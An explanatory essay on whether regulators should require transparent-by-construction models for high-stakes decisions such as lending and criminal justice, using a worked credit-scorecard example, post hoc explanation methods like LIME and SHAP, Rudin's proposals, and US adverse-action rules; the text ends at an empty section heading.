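# Should Regulators Ever Mandate Transparent-by-Construction Architectures for High-Stakes AI?

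## What would a rule requiring transparent-by-construction AI demand?

Banks, hospitals, employers and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, which scan needs a second look, or how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Developers usually build these models with machine learning, in which a program searches for the formula that best predicts the known outcomes of past cases. An organisation then applies that formula to new people. Some formulas are short enough to fit on an index card, but others contain thousands or billions of numbers, and nobody, including their developers, can trace how they produced a particular answer.

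A model is transparent by construction if a person can follow its actual path from input to output without a second model to explain it. An architecture mandate is a legal rule about what kind of model people may build or use, not how well it must perform. Some forms of this rule would forbid far more than others. The differences are easiest to see in lending, because lenders have used readable models since the late 1950s.

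### One loan application, two kinds of model

The readable model in lending is the credit scorecard. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) explains that the model builder divides each input into ranges and assigns points to each range. The applicant's score is the sum of those points. A typical model has eight to fifteen inputs, and each lender picks its own cutoff. The invented card below has three inputs and a cutoff of 80.

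| Input | Range | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | below 50% | 40 |
| | 50% to 90% | 20 |
| | above 90% | 0 |
| Late payments in the past two years | none | 50 |
| | one | 25 |
| | two or more | 0 |
| Age of oldest account | over 10 years | 30 |
| | 3 to 10 years | 20 |
| | under 3 years | 5 |

Suppose Ana, the applicant, owes $3,100 on cards with a combined limit of $5,000. She is using 62% of her limit, which earns 20 points. She has paid late once, which earns 25, and her oldest account is six years old, which earns another 20. Her score is 20 + 25 + 20 = 65. That is below the cutoff of 80, so the lender turns her down.

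Anyone with the scorecard can reconstruct this decision. Out of a maximum of 120 points, Ana lost 25 for the late payment, 20 for her card balances and 10 for the age of her account, so the lender can list its reasons in order of size. Ana can also work out that the result would have changed if she had had no late payment, which would have given her 90 points, or a debt under $2,500, which would have given her 85. An older account alone would have brought her only to 75, which is not enough. If the late payment belongs to somebody else with a similar name, she knows the mistake took 25 points off her score. An auditor can check every possible applicant, because the scorecard allows only 27 combinations.

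The scorecard shows Ana how to raise her score, but not whether paying down her credit cards would make her a safer borrower. Its points come from a statistical fit to past borrowers, and *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) warns that a readable model of this sort does not provide causal understanding.

A boosted-tree model would process the same facts through many decision trees. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. Boosting builds hundreds of small trees one after another, fits each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their numbers to produce a score. Ana's application might go through 500 trees, each contributing a small number. One tree uses late payments only if the applicant is using more than 58% of her limit; another uses them only if her oldest account is under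 seven years old. So there is no single figure for how much the late payment lowered her score, because the effect depends on her other answers, and in a different way in each tree. Someone could print all the trees and check the sum but still have no usable idea of what the model does. An analyst could chart the results if there were only three inputs, but a credit record can yield hundreds.

A neural network is worse in this respect. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a simple nonlinear function to each total and passes the results to the next layer. After a few layers, every number the network computes is a blend of all the original inputs, and no weight stands for anything a loan officer would recognise.

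### Explanations made afterwards

A lender with an opaque model can still give Ana reasons by using a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output by approximating the model. One common method, LIME, generates many imaginary applicants who differ slightly from Ana, has the opaque model score them, and fits a simple weighted sum to those scores. The inputs with the largest weights become the reasons. Another method, SHAP, divides the gap between Ana's score and an average score among her inputs.

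In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) defines an explanation in this sense as a separate model that is supposed to reproduce most of what the opaque one does. A scorecard needs no separate model, because the card used to make the decision also explains it. This difference matters when someone objects to a decision. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) points out that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation that a different system built. Ana might prove that a listed reason was mistaken, and the lender might truthfully answer that the model had never relied on it. Rudin's argument for transparent models starts from this gap between the explanation and the model.

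### Too complicated, or merely secret

Rudin distinguishes models that are too complicated for anyone to comprehend from models that a company keeps secret. These two kinds of opacity need different remedies. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest, appears to be secret but not especially complicated. It takes more than 130 factors, but Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could interpret it if its owner published it. Disclosure would therefore be enough to make a model like COMPAS transparent. A neural network would need a different design, because its owner could publish every weight and readers still wouldn't understand it.

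Secrecy and complexity also reinforce each other. A very simple secret model is easy to reverse-engineer, so, as Rudin notes, a company that makes its money selling scores has a motive to make its model more complicated than the task requires. A mandate that addressed only complexity would let Ana's lender keep its scorecard secret.

In *How the machine thinks*, Jenna Burrell lists technical illiteracy as a source of opacity, along with secrecy and complexity, because most people cannot read code, however simple. The requirement that "a person can follow it" therefore doesn't specify which person. A rule written for Ana would have to be stricter than one written for a bank examiner with a statistics degree.

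### The main transparent designs

Scorecards are the oldest of these models. Hanselle, Heid and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning*, note their long use in healthcare and justice. Rudin traces them back at least to a 1928 parole model, which gave people points towards a prediction of failure for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". A readable model can therefore be a bad one, though its faults are at least easy to see.

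A rule list is a series of if-then statements in a fixed order, where the first one that fits decides the case. Rudin's example predicts arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20; failing that, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences; failing that, if there are more than three priors. Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest. A program called CORELS found this list in court data from Florida by minimising

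(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is the price of length. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule earns its place only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

Additive models keep the scorecard's sum but replace each block of points with a curve, so that using 62% of a limit can count slightly differently from using 63%. Some also include terms for pairs of inputs. A person can plot each curve and look for anything odd. Boosted trees can also belong to this class. If each tree uses only one input, an analyst can group the trees by input and draw one curve for each group. A statute that banned "boosted trees" by name would therefore ban some models that people can read.

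Other models are constrained so that a factor can push the result in only one direction. For example, an extra late payment can never help an applicant. Applicants would care about this guarantee, but a developer can build it into a neural network that is otherwise unreadable. Rudin places such lightly constrained models at one end of a spectrum and fully transparent models at the other.

None of this works well on images, because the inputs are pixels and a list of points per pixel would be meaningless to people. One alternative is a concept bottleneck, which forces a neural network's output to pass through concepts that people can name. A network reading a knee X-ray would first score "narrowed joint space" and "bone spurs", then combine those scores into an arthritis grade. A doctor can check the scores and see how they add up, though the path from the pixels to "bone spurs" remains as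 opaque as before. Rudin describes a related design that compares parts of a picture with stored parts of training pictures (this throat looks like that sparrow's throat) and classifies the picture by a weighted sum of the similarities.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that researchers have no consensus on what makes a model interpretable, beyond a general view that rules, scores, regressions and trees are comprehensible when they have few parameters. A decision tree with 200 conditions is too large to follow, but a cap on size would wrongly exclude some models. Rudin imagines a lending model made of hundreds of short grounds for refusal, such as "at least four bad past trades", any one of which is enough to reject an applicant. The full model would run to pages, but a rejected applicant needs to see only the ground that applied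 to her, which is the true and sufficient reason for the refusal. Whether such a model would satisfy the rule again depends on who has to be able to follow it.

### Four rules of rising strictness

The mildest rule is a reason-giving duty, which requires the decision-maker to tell a person why a decision went against them, whatever model produced it. India's central bank requires lenders to give the main reasons in writing when they reject a loan application, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). US lenders must also give rejected applicants a statement of reasons, called an adverse action notice. If the duty requires only reasons, Ana's lender could satisfy it with the scorecard, or with boosted trees and a post hoc explanation. Such a duty does not mandate an architecture, although it may nudge lenders towards models whose reasons are easy to read off.

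A stricter rule would require a transparent model unless an opaque one is shown to be better. Rudin proposed a version that would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. To use an opaque model, Ana's lender would have to build both kinds, test them on the same past borrowers and show that the opaque one performed better. The rule would have to specify how large the gap must be, how to measure it and who must search for a transparent alternative, since a company that doesn't want to find one can do a poor search. Rudin also proposed a softer form, in which the seller of an opaque model would only have to report how accurate the interpretable methods were.

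A ban on opaque models for a named use applies regardless of how they compare with transparent ones. A lender could not use boosted trees even if they would cut its losses by a fifth. Because the ban applies even where it reduces accuracy, accuracy cannot be its main justification. Its defenders need another, such as that people are entitled to contest the real basis of a decision about their liberty or livelihood.

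The strictest rule would restrict what developers may build. It might, for example, require frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to reason in text that people can read. Such a rule would apply before anyone had chosen a use for the model, so it would also affect harmless uses. Milder rules would let companies train any model and bind only the bank, hospital or court that uses it.

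### The alternative: regulating results

Most regulators would first turn to an outcome standard, which sets the result a system must achieve and leaves its design free. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), gives the emissions limit as the model case. A factory must stay under the limit, but its operator may choose how. For Ana's lender, an outcome standard might cap the error in predicted defaults, overall and for each protected group, without specifying whether the model must be a tree or a scorecard.

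Since the early 1990s, US presidents have ordered federal agencies to specify performance objectives wherever feasible, as Lori Bennear and Coglianese recount in The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*. The usual argument is that firms will find cheaper and better methods than a regulator would prescribe. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, generally favours performance standards but concedes that a design rule offers certainty, because a firm that follows the prescribed design can be confident that it complies.

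Outcome standards work only if someone can measure the outcome. Volkswagen evaded US limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years, and Coglianese uses the case to warn that firms can abuse the flexibility these standards give them. Lending outcomes are also hard to measure, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A standard can also omit something that matters. New Zealand's building code set requirements for durability and stability but not for keeping out rain, and by one account Bennear and Coglianese cite, that helped to produce tens of thousands of rotting homes. An error cap on Ana's lender would omit her interest in knowing the reasons for its decision. Still, Bennear and Coglianese knew of no systematic study that compared the two approaches on the same problem, so neither side can cite much of a track record.

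Design standards and outcome standards are also harder to separate than they look. Suppose a law required the reasons given to Ana to match, exactly and in every case, what the model computed. As Rudin observes, an explanation that was perfectly faithful to the model would be the model itself, so only a transparent design could comply. The White House budget office has called it misleading to describe a rule as a performance standard when there is only one feasible way to meet it. The degree of faithfulness a statute requires may therefore determine what lenders can build, even if the statute never mentions architecture.

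### Which decisions count as high-stakes

The laws in question share no single definition of "high-stakes". US law regulates by sector, with separate rules for credit and medical devices. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies according to the effect on the person. Its Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The EU's AI Act lists "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's examples include credit scoring, CV sorting, exam scoring, police evaluation of evidence, visa applications and help with court rulings, as well as safety components of products such as surgical robots. The obligations apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

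A system is on that list because of its intended purpose, not the kind of model it uses, as the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains. Boosted trees that score borrowers are high-risk, but the same kind of model is almost unregulated when used to filter spam. General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because they have no single purpose, and the Act has separate rules for them. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk. A readable model and an unreadable one trained with the same amount of computation would fall on the same side of this threshold.

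## Why require transparent models instead of explanations of opaque ones?

Ana's lender could score her with boosted trees, run LIME or SHAP on the result and send her a list of reasons. The main argument for an architecture mandate, which comes from Rudin, is that these reasons can't always be right and Ana can't tell when they are wrong. If they were always right, there would be little point in making the lender go back to a scorecard.

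### Why an explanation has to differ from the model

If a model is too complicated for people to follow, any explanation short enough to read must give a different result in at least one case. Suppose a post hoc explanation matched the boosted trees for every possible applicant. The lender could then discard the trees and score people with the explanation, so the original model would not have been too complicated to follow.

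Rudin then imagines an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time, which means it is wrong for one applicant in ten. The lender can check whether the explanation and the model gave Ana the same answer. It is much harder to check whether they reached it in the same way, which is what she wants to know when she asks for reasons.

An explanation can match an opaque model's outputs but misdescribe how the model works. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores from COMPAS, a secret tool for predicting re-arrest. The formula used race as an input, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a formula that uses race can imitate a model that doesn't. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations. In that case, ProPublica's formula tracked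 the scores but was wrong about how COMPAS produced them. Rudin would call such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

The argument also depends on the moral premise that nobody should lose a loan or their liberty for reasons that may be false when true ones are available. Its factual premise is that true reasons usually are available, because on data like credit files and criminal records a transparent model can predict about as well as an opaque one. Rudin reports never having found a high-stakes problem that needed a fully opaque model. If transparent models were less accurate for some use, regulators would have to judge how much accuracy to give up for true reasons.

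The logical step applies only to explanations of a whole model, though, and a short statement about a single decision can be exactly true. Suppose the lender reruns its boosted trees with Ana's debt cut to $2,400, and the application passes. The lender can then tell her that she would have got the loan with $700 less debt. This is called a counterfactual explanation, and it involves no approximation because it reports the model's actual output for the changed application.

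Rudin replies that the smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person, since paying off $700 is easy for one applicant and out of reach for another. There may also be several true counterfactuals, and the lender picks which to send, whereas the scorecard would show Ana all of them.

A counterfactual also doesn't help someone who has to combine the score with facts the model never received. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges must somehow factor it in themselves, and Rudin suspects that many of them don't know it was left out. A judge with a readable score would notice the omission.

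Rudin's claim that "explanations must be wrong" is too strong if applied to every kind of explanation. Some are exact but partial, and those meant to give the model's overall reasons are approximations.

Rudin also objects that complicated tools are prone to typing errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130), compared with 3% for a form with three. This is an argument for short models rather than transparent ones. An additive model with 130 readable curves would be subject to just as many typing errors, although someone might find them sooner.

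### How often explanations mislead

Explanations of an opaque model can hide deliberate discrimination. In the best-known early test, *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) deliberately built discriminatory models. One classified 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, by race alone, and another sorted 1,000 German loan applicants by gender alone. The explanation tools LIME and SHAP made both models look harmless. A dishonest lender could therefore pass an inspection that relied on these tools, but the test doesn't show how often they mislead when nobody is trying to cheat.

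*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) tested six explanation methods on eight kinds of ordinary model and four real-world datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed. The researchers also asked data scientists how they handled such disagreements. In 86% of the responses, they either described an arbitrary habit, such as sticking with a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the disagreement. If one method ranks Ana's late payment as the main reason and another ranks her card balances first, a lender with a favourite method will send her that method's explanation.

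Those results are several years old, but tests from 2026 still find errors and give a better idea of their size. The neatest design applies explanation methods to a transparent model, because the correct explanation is then known. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) did this with a model that screens for heart disease, and compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true ranking. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2.

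| Method applied to the transparent model | τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP (the KernelSHAP version), 25 samples | 0.724 | 86% |
| SHAP (the KernelSHAP version), 500 samples | 0.870 | 94% |
| LIME, any number of samples | about 0.626 | 81% |

More computation helped SHAP but not LIME. LIME's list of the ten strongest inputs had an overlap score of 0.45 with the true list, or about six correct inputs out of ten. These figures show that a method can misreport a model simple enough for a person to read directly. They don't give the share of individual patients who would receive a wrong reason, because they describe the model's behaviour across everyone in the data.

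The size of the error also depends on the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested explanations on groups of models that predict about equally well but work differently. SHAP's rankings scored 0.58 to 0.66 for faithfulness on Californian house prices, where random guessing would score about 0, but 0.20 to 0.35 on wine quality, which has eleven correlated chemical inputs. The paper also tested whether explanations respond in proportion. LIME failed this test 33% of the time and SHAP 51% on the housing data, and both failed about 70% of the time on the wine data. Credit records probably resemble the wine data more closely, because late payments, high balances and short histories tend to go together.

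Correlated inputs make discrimination especially hard to detect. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) points out that SHAP divides credit between a protected attribute, such as race, and the inputs that stand in for it. It does so based on their correlations rather than what drove the score, so it can hide discrimination by giving the credit to the stand-ins. An audit based on such explanations can't certify that a model is fair. The paper's remedies include transparent designs, but also audits that inspect an opaque model's internal weights directly, which would not need a mandate.

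A lender also can't judge an explanation by whether it stays the same. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) compared three methods and found that LIME was the most robust and KernelSHAP the least, but LIME had low faithfulness with the settings tested. Ana could therefore ask twice and get the same wrong reasons both times.

The methods still have uses despite these results. SHAP does far better than chance, and a developer looking for faults can work with a tool that is right most of the time. But Ana gets one letter about one decision, and her remedy depends on whether that letter is accurate.

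### The rule that Rudin put to the Senate

Rudin's *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement for the US Senate's AI forum in late 2023, proposed a rule based on this argument. The rule would forbid opaque models in high-stakes decisions that deeply affect someone's life, unless nobody can build an equally accurate transparent model for the task.

The rule applies only to uncertain outcomes predicted from tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet. Rudin contrasts tabular data with "raw" data such as photographs, where complex models do help. A program should be able to tell whether a picture contains a chair more than 99% of the time. Nobody can predict with that confidence whether a prisoner will commit another crime, and Rudin holds that extra complexity doesn't help there. The statement says that interpretable neural networks can often be built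 for images too, but it doesn't extend the rule to images.

At a minimum, the rule would cover bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions. Rudin's medical example is 2HELPS2B, a points card for critically ill patients. Neurologists read a few features from recordings of the patient's brain activity, add up the points and look up the risk of a seizure. A machine learning program chose the points, and Rudin reports that no opaque model built from the same patient data could beat the card.

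There are two exceptions, one for models that are 100% accurate and one for results that people can easily check. The second could matter a lot. A model that reads printed account numbers could be opaque because a clerk can compare its output with the page, but no one can check a parole prediction when it is made.

The wording is also stricter than in Rudin's earlier proposal, which barred an opaque model when an equally accurate transparent one *exists*. A company could comply with that proposal by testing existing alternatives. Under the Senate version, the test is whether such a model *can be constructed*. A company that searched for six months and failed would still not have proved that no such model could be built, so a regulator would have to decide how much searching is enough.

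Rudin admits that a mandate applied too broadly could drive companies out of areas where machine learning might do some good. To counter this, Rudin suggests paying a developer a lump sum for a transparent model and then releasing it to the public. The payment would replace licence income, since licences are hard to sell for a formula anyone can copy onto a card.

### A right to a glass box in criminal cases

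*The Right to a Glass Box* (Garrett and Rudin, 2024) goes further for criminal investigations. It calls for legislation that would require a "glass box", meaning a transparent model, for most police uses of AI in those investigations. The requirement would apply if the AI could produce information that helps to investigate and potentially convict someone. That would include facial recognition and the analysis of DNA mixtures, which are not the kind of spreadsheet problem that the Senate rule covers.

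They propose a strong presumption in favor of transparent models. The burden would be on the government to overcome it by showing something like a compelling state interest. They say national security might justify secrecy, provided that independent researchers have vetted the system. They also allow that a future opaque system might perform so much better that a court should accept it with post hoc explanations. The burden could be lighter outside criminal cases, for example when an airport uses facial recognition to speed up queues.

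Their best example comes from New York City, where a federal judge ordered the chief medical examiner's office to disclose the source code of its program for analysing mixed DNA samples. Problems with the program's accuracy then came to light, and the office stopped using it. A trial judge later noted estimates that the chance of an incorrect conclusion exceeded 50% when a sample contained DNA from four or more people. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, an appeals court refused to let independent scientists review similar software, partly on the grounds that its owner couldn't sell something available for free.

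In both cases the immediate problem was secrecy. Disclosure exposed the New York program's faults without any change to its design, so that case supports a disclosure rule at least as well as an architecture mandate. Garrett and Rudin need another argument to show that design matters too, and they draw it from the US rules of evidence. Under Rule 702, a judge must ask whether an expert's method is reliable and whether the expert applied it reliably to the facts of the case. A program that is right on average may still be wrong about a particular defendant. A defence lawyer can check each entry on a nine-item worksheet and find, for example, an arrest that belongs to somebody else, but could not do the same with a neural network even if its code were published.

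### Objections to the mandate

Babic and Cohen (2023) accept half of this case in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*. They call post hoc explanations "insincere-by-design" and find three faults in them. Many different explanations can fit the same decision, so Ana can't safely plan around the one she gets. An explanation may also list factors that could have produced the decision without identifying the ones that did. And because it comes after the fact, it can't be grounds for blame. A loan officer who refused Ana because of her race would deserve a different response from one who misread her file, and people need to know the officer's actual reasons to tell which happened.

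Unlike Rudin, Babic and Cohen think that in medicine and elsewhere the most accurate model sometimes cannot be made transparent, and they want lawmakers to face that trade-off openly. A legislature that followed them might let a hospital use an opaque model to read scans, without claiming to explain it, while requiring a scorecard for parole decisions. This seems a better starting point for legislation than assuming that transparency never reduces accuracy, though the legislature would still have to decide how many more missed diagnoses to accept in exchange for a transparent model.

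The philosopher Alex John London questions whether understanding deserves so much weight in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and the evidence that it relieved pain justified this. By that standard, a hospital should ask whether a diagnostic model has done well in a proper trial. A rule that favoured a readable but less accurate model would then harm patients to provide an explanation they don't need.

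*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to credit, employment and criminal justice. The fallacy in the title is to treat knowledge of a system's inner workings as the decisive condition for using it. Society licenses surgeons without knowing how their brains reach a judgement, relying instead on exams, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to take the licence away. Likewise, an opaque model could be safe for a narrow use if someone can check its outputs. If nobody monitors a model or is accountable for it, it could be unfit for use even if it is transparent.

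In place of transparency they propose six requirements for each use of a model:

- a defined domain in which the model may be used
- independent checks on its outputs
- monitoring after release
- a named party who is accountable
- a way for affected people to get reasons and appeal
- a procedure for withdrawing the model

If any one is missing, the use doesn't go ahead, however well the model scores on the rest.

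Relying on outcome evidence, as London and Konrad and colleagues would, is less opposed to Rudin's position than it sounds, since the Senate rule already exempts results that people can easily check. They disagree about decisions whose results people can't easily check. A drug trial compares treated patients with untreated ones and counts who recovers. But a lender doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid, and a parole board never learns what a prisoner it kept inside would have done. In those cases, the outcome evidence lacks the results that a rejected person most needs.

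When people have a right to reasons and an appeal, the reasons they receive may be unfaithful to an opaque model if LIME or SHAP supplies them. This weakens the argument of Konrad and colleagues, who point to counterfactual explanations and adverse action notices as proof that people can contest such a model's decisions. The other safeguards are often missing too. Their paper cites a review in which only 9.0% of documents for AI medical devices approved in the US included a prospective study of how the device performed after release.

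Critics' evidence against relying on a model's inner workings mostly concerns large neural networks. In one clinical test, researchers found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well they could detect hazard information inside a model and how well the model's output reflected it. A scorecard has no such gap, because its points add up to the score. The objection is therefore strongest against a rule requiring developers to explain the inner workings of a large network, and weaker against one requiring a lender to use a small, readable model.

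### What people do with a transparent model

Even if a mandate gave every loan officer and judge a readable model, they might make worse decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited online.

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw a model with two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half saw the model's workings, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while the rest saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and, in the main comparisons, the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model. In the first experiment, participants guessed the model's prediction for each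 apartment, saw the actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the workings of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input black box, even though following them would have helped. On ordinary apartments, participants who had any of the models did better than those who had none, and would have done better still by copying their model's predictions.

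The model priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, or $1,050,000 in total. Surprisingly, people who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the prediction less than people who saw only a black box. The result was more mixed for a less unusual apartment with two bathrooms. A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth to match typical American homes, produced much the same pattern.

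In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw any model, and this time the group with the visible workings did no worse at catching the mistakes. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Visible workings again made people worse at catching mistakes, but only when they had not seen the warning. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that people were probably too busy with the model's numbers to notice the odd apartment.

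The participants were members of the public who were paid a couple of dollars to price apartments. A loan officer who has used the same scorecard for five years may not be distracted by it. The black-box groups also got no explanation, so the experiments don't show whether people would do better with a scorecard or with boosted trees and a SHAP chart, which is the comparison a regulator faces. The chart might also distract people.

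Hiding a model's workings does not prevent misplaced trust either. In a later field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Konrad and colleagues cite, consultants worked on a complex management task beyond the AI's abilities. Those who used the AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those who worked without it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues don't recommend abandoning transparent models. They note that policymakers may need to see inside a model used in court to check that it doesn't rely on race or a stand-in for it. In their own study, they read the model's coefficients, saw that it overvalued bathrooms, and used this to find apartments it would misprice. They say this would have been harder with a black box. An auditor with time to study a model can use its workings in a way that someone making a quick estimate can't.

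A mandate could take advantage of this by requiring a readable model and giving examiners and courts full access to it, while the loan officer's screen showed a score and a warning about unusual applicants, with the workings available on request. This would be harder to do in a courtroom, because the judge who has to check the score also relies on it. The third experiment suggests that it could help to have the judge write down an estimate before seeing the score, but none of the experiments involved decisions about sending someone to prison.

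## How have US credit-denial rules shaped the models lenders use?

For about fifty years, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, but federal law has never required them to use a particular kind of model. Lending is therefore a good test of whether a duty to give reasons can change how companies build models.

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to stop credit discrimination, at first mainly against women, and in 1976 added a requirement that lenders give reasons for denying credit. The detailed rules are in Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, maintains the regulation and an official commentary on how to comply.

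### What lenders must tell a refused applicant

Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days after receiving Ana's completed application to tell her its decision. If it turns her down, it must either give her the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. A letter saying only that she failed to reach a qualifying score would break the rule.

The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal factor. If the age of Ana's car was one, the lender must tell her so, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, but thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

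But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against Ana. It can write "length of residence" without adding that she hasn't lived at her address for long enough. Her letter could therefore say only "late payments" and "credit use", with no score, cutoff or points.

The duty also applies to human decisions. If a loan officer refuses Ana, the reasons must be things the officer actually reviewed in her file. If she passes a scoring stage and then fails the officer's review, the reasons must come from the review.

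The CFPB's circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) gives two reasons Congress required lenders to explain credit denials: lenders who know they must explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their credit or correct a mistake. The notices serve both purposes only if the stated reasons are true.

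### Picking the reasons from a scorecard

Even with a scorecard, the lender has to decide which reasons are the principal ones. Ana's total was 15 points below the cutoff. To say which input hurt her score most, the lender needs a baseline to compare her points with.

The CFPB says the lender can compare Ana's points for each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or just above the cutoff, or with the average among all applicants. The reasons for denial are the factors on which she fell furthest below that average. The CFPB also accepts other methods that give substantially similar results.

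Suppose that of every five applicants who scored between 80 and 90, four earned 40 points for card balances, 25 for late payments and 20 for account age, and one earned 0, 50 and 30. Their averages are then 32, 30 and 22. Applicants as a whole average 22, 38 and 26, because they have higher card balances but fewer late payments and older accounts.

| Input | Ana's points | Average near the cutoff | Ana's shortfall | Average of all applicants | Ana's shortfall |
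|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 20 | 32 | 12 | 22 | 2 |
| Late payments | 25 | 30 | 5 | 38 | 13 |
| Account age | 20 | 22 | 2 | 26 | 6 |

If the lender compares Ana with people who barely passed, her top two reasons are credit use and late payments. If it compares her with everyone, the top two are late payments and account age. Credit use drops from first place to last, even though her application and the scorecard are the same.

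Both letters would comply with the regulation and contain no false statements. A transparent model fixes how many points Ana gets for each input, but the "principal reason" also depends on a comparison that the lender chooses and doesn't have to disclose. With the scorecard itself, she could make any comparison she liked.

### Picking the reasons from an opaque model

Suppose the lender uses boosted trees, which give Ana a score of 42 against the same cutoff of 80. This model has no separate points for late payments, so the lender can't apply either of the CFPB's comparisons as written. It can instead use Shapley values, which the SHAP tool estimates.

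The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised Shapley values in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. Here the model's inputs take the place of the people, and the amount to divide is the gap between Ana's score and a comparison applicant's score.

The lender can compare Ana with an applicant who only just passed, with a score of 82. That applicant uses 45% of their available credit, has no late payments and has a ten-year-old account. Ana uses 62%, has one late payment and has a six-year-old account. The lender can't follow the model's trees, but it can replace the other applicant's details with Ana's in every combination and see how the score changes.

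| Details taken from Ana | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 82 |
| Credit use | 72 |
| Late payment | 82 |
| Account age | 77 |
| Credit use and late payment | 57 |
| Credit use and account age | 67 |
| Late payment and account age | 67 |
| All three | 42 |

On its own, the late payment costs nothing. After the lender has switched in Ana's credit use, it costs 15 points (72 to 57), and after both other details it costs 25 (67 to 42). Shapley's answer is to average the cost over every possible order:

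φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where φᵢ is the share of input i, S is the set of Ana's details switched in before i, and v(S) is the score that the model gives with those details. Three inputs can go in six orders. The table gives the points lost at each switch.

| Order of switching | Credit use | Late payment | Account age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use, late payment, age | 10 | 15 | 15 |
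| Use, age, late payment | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| Late payment, use, age | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Late payment, age, use | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Age, use, late payment | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| Age, late payment, use | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| **Average** | **17.5** | **12.5** | **10** |

The averages add up to 40, which is the whole gap between 82 and 42. The letter would list credit use and late payments.

Suppose the lender instead picks a comparison applicant who is more typical of everyone who applies. Like Ana, this person uses 62% of the available credit, but has no late payments and a ten-year-old account. The model gives this person 72, which is 30 points more than Ana. Credit use explains none of the difference, because it is the same for both. The late payment lowers the score by 15 points if the lender switches it in before account age and by 25 if afterwards, for an average of 20. Account age explains the other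 10. The letter would now list late payments and account age.

The choice of comparison matters here too, but neither letter lists the only pair of changes that would get Ana approved. If she had fixed both problems in the letter that lists credit use and late payments, she would score 77 and still be refused. Fixing both problems in the other letter would bring her only to 72. With lower card balances and an older account, she would score 82 and pass, even with her late payment.

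The arithmetic is correct in every case, but Shapley values only divide up the gap between two scores. They don't identify a change that would get Ana the loan. A model with 300 inputs has 2^300 combinations, so actual software tries a sample of them, and it usually averages over many comparison applicants instead of using one.

### The circulars and their withdrawal

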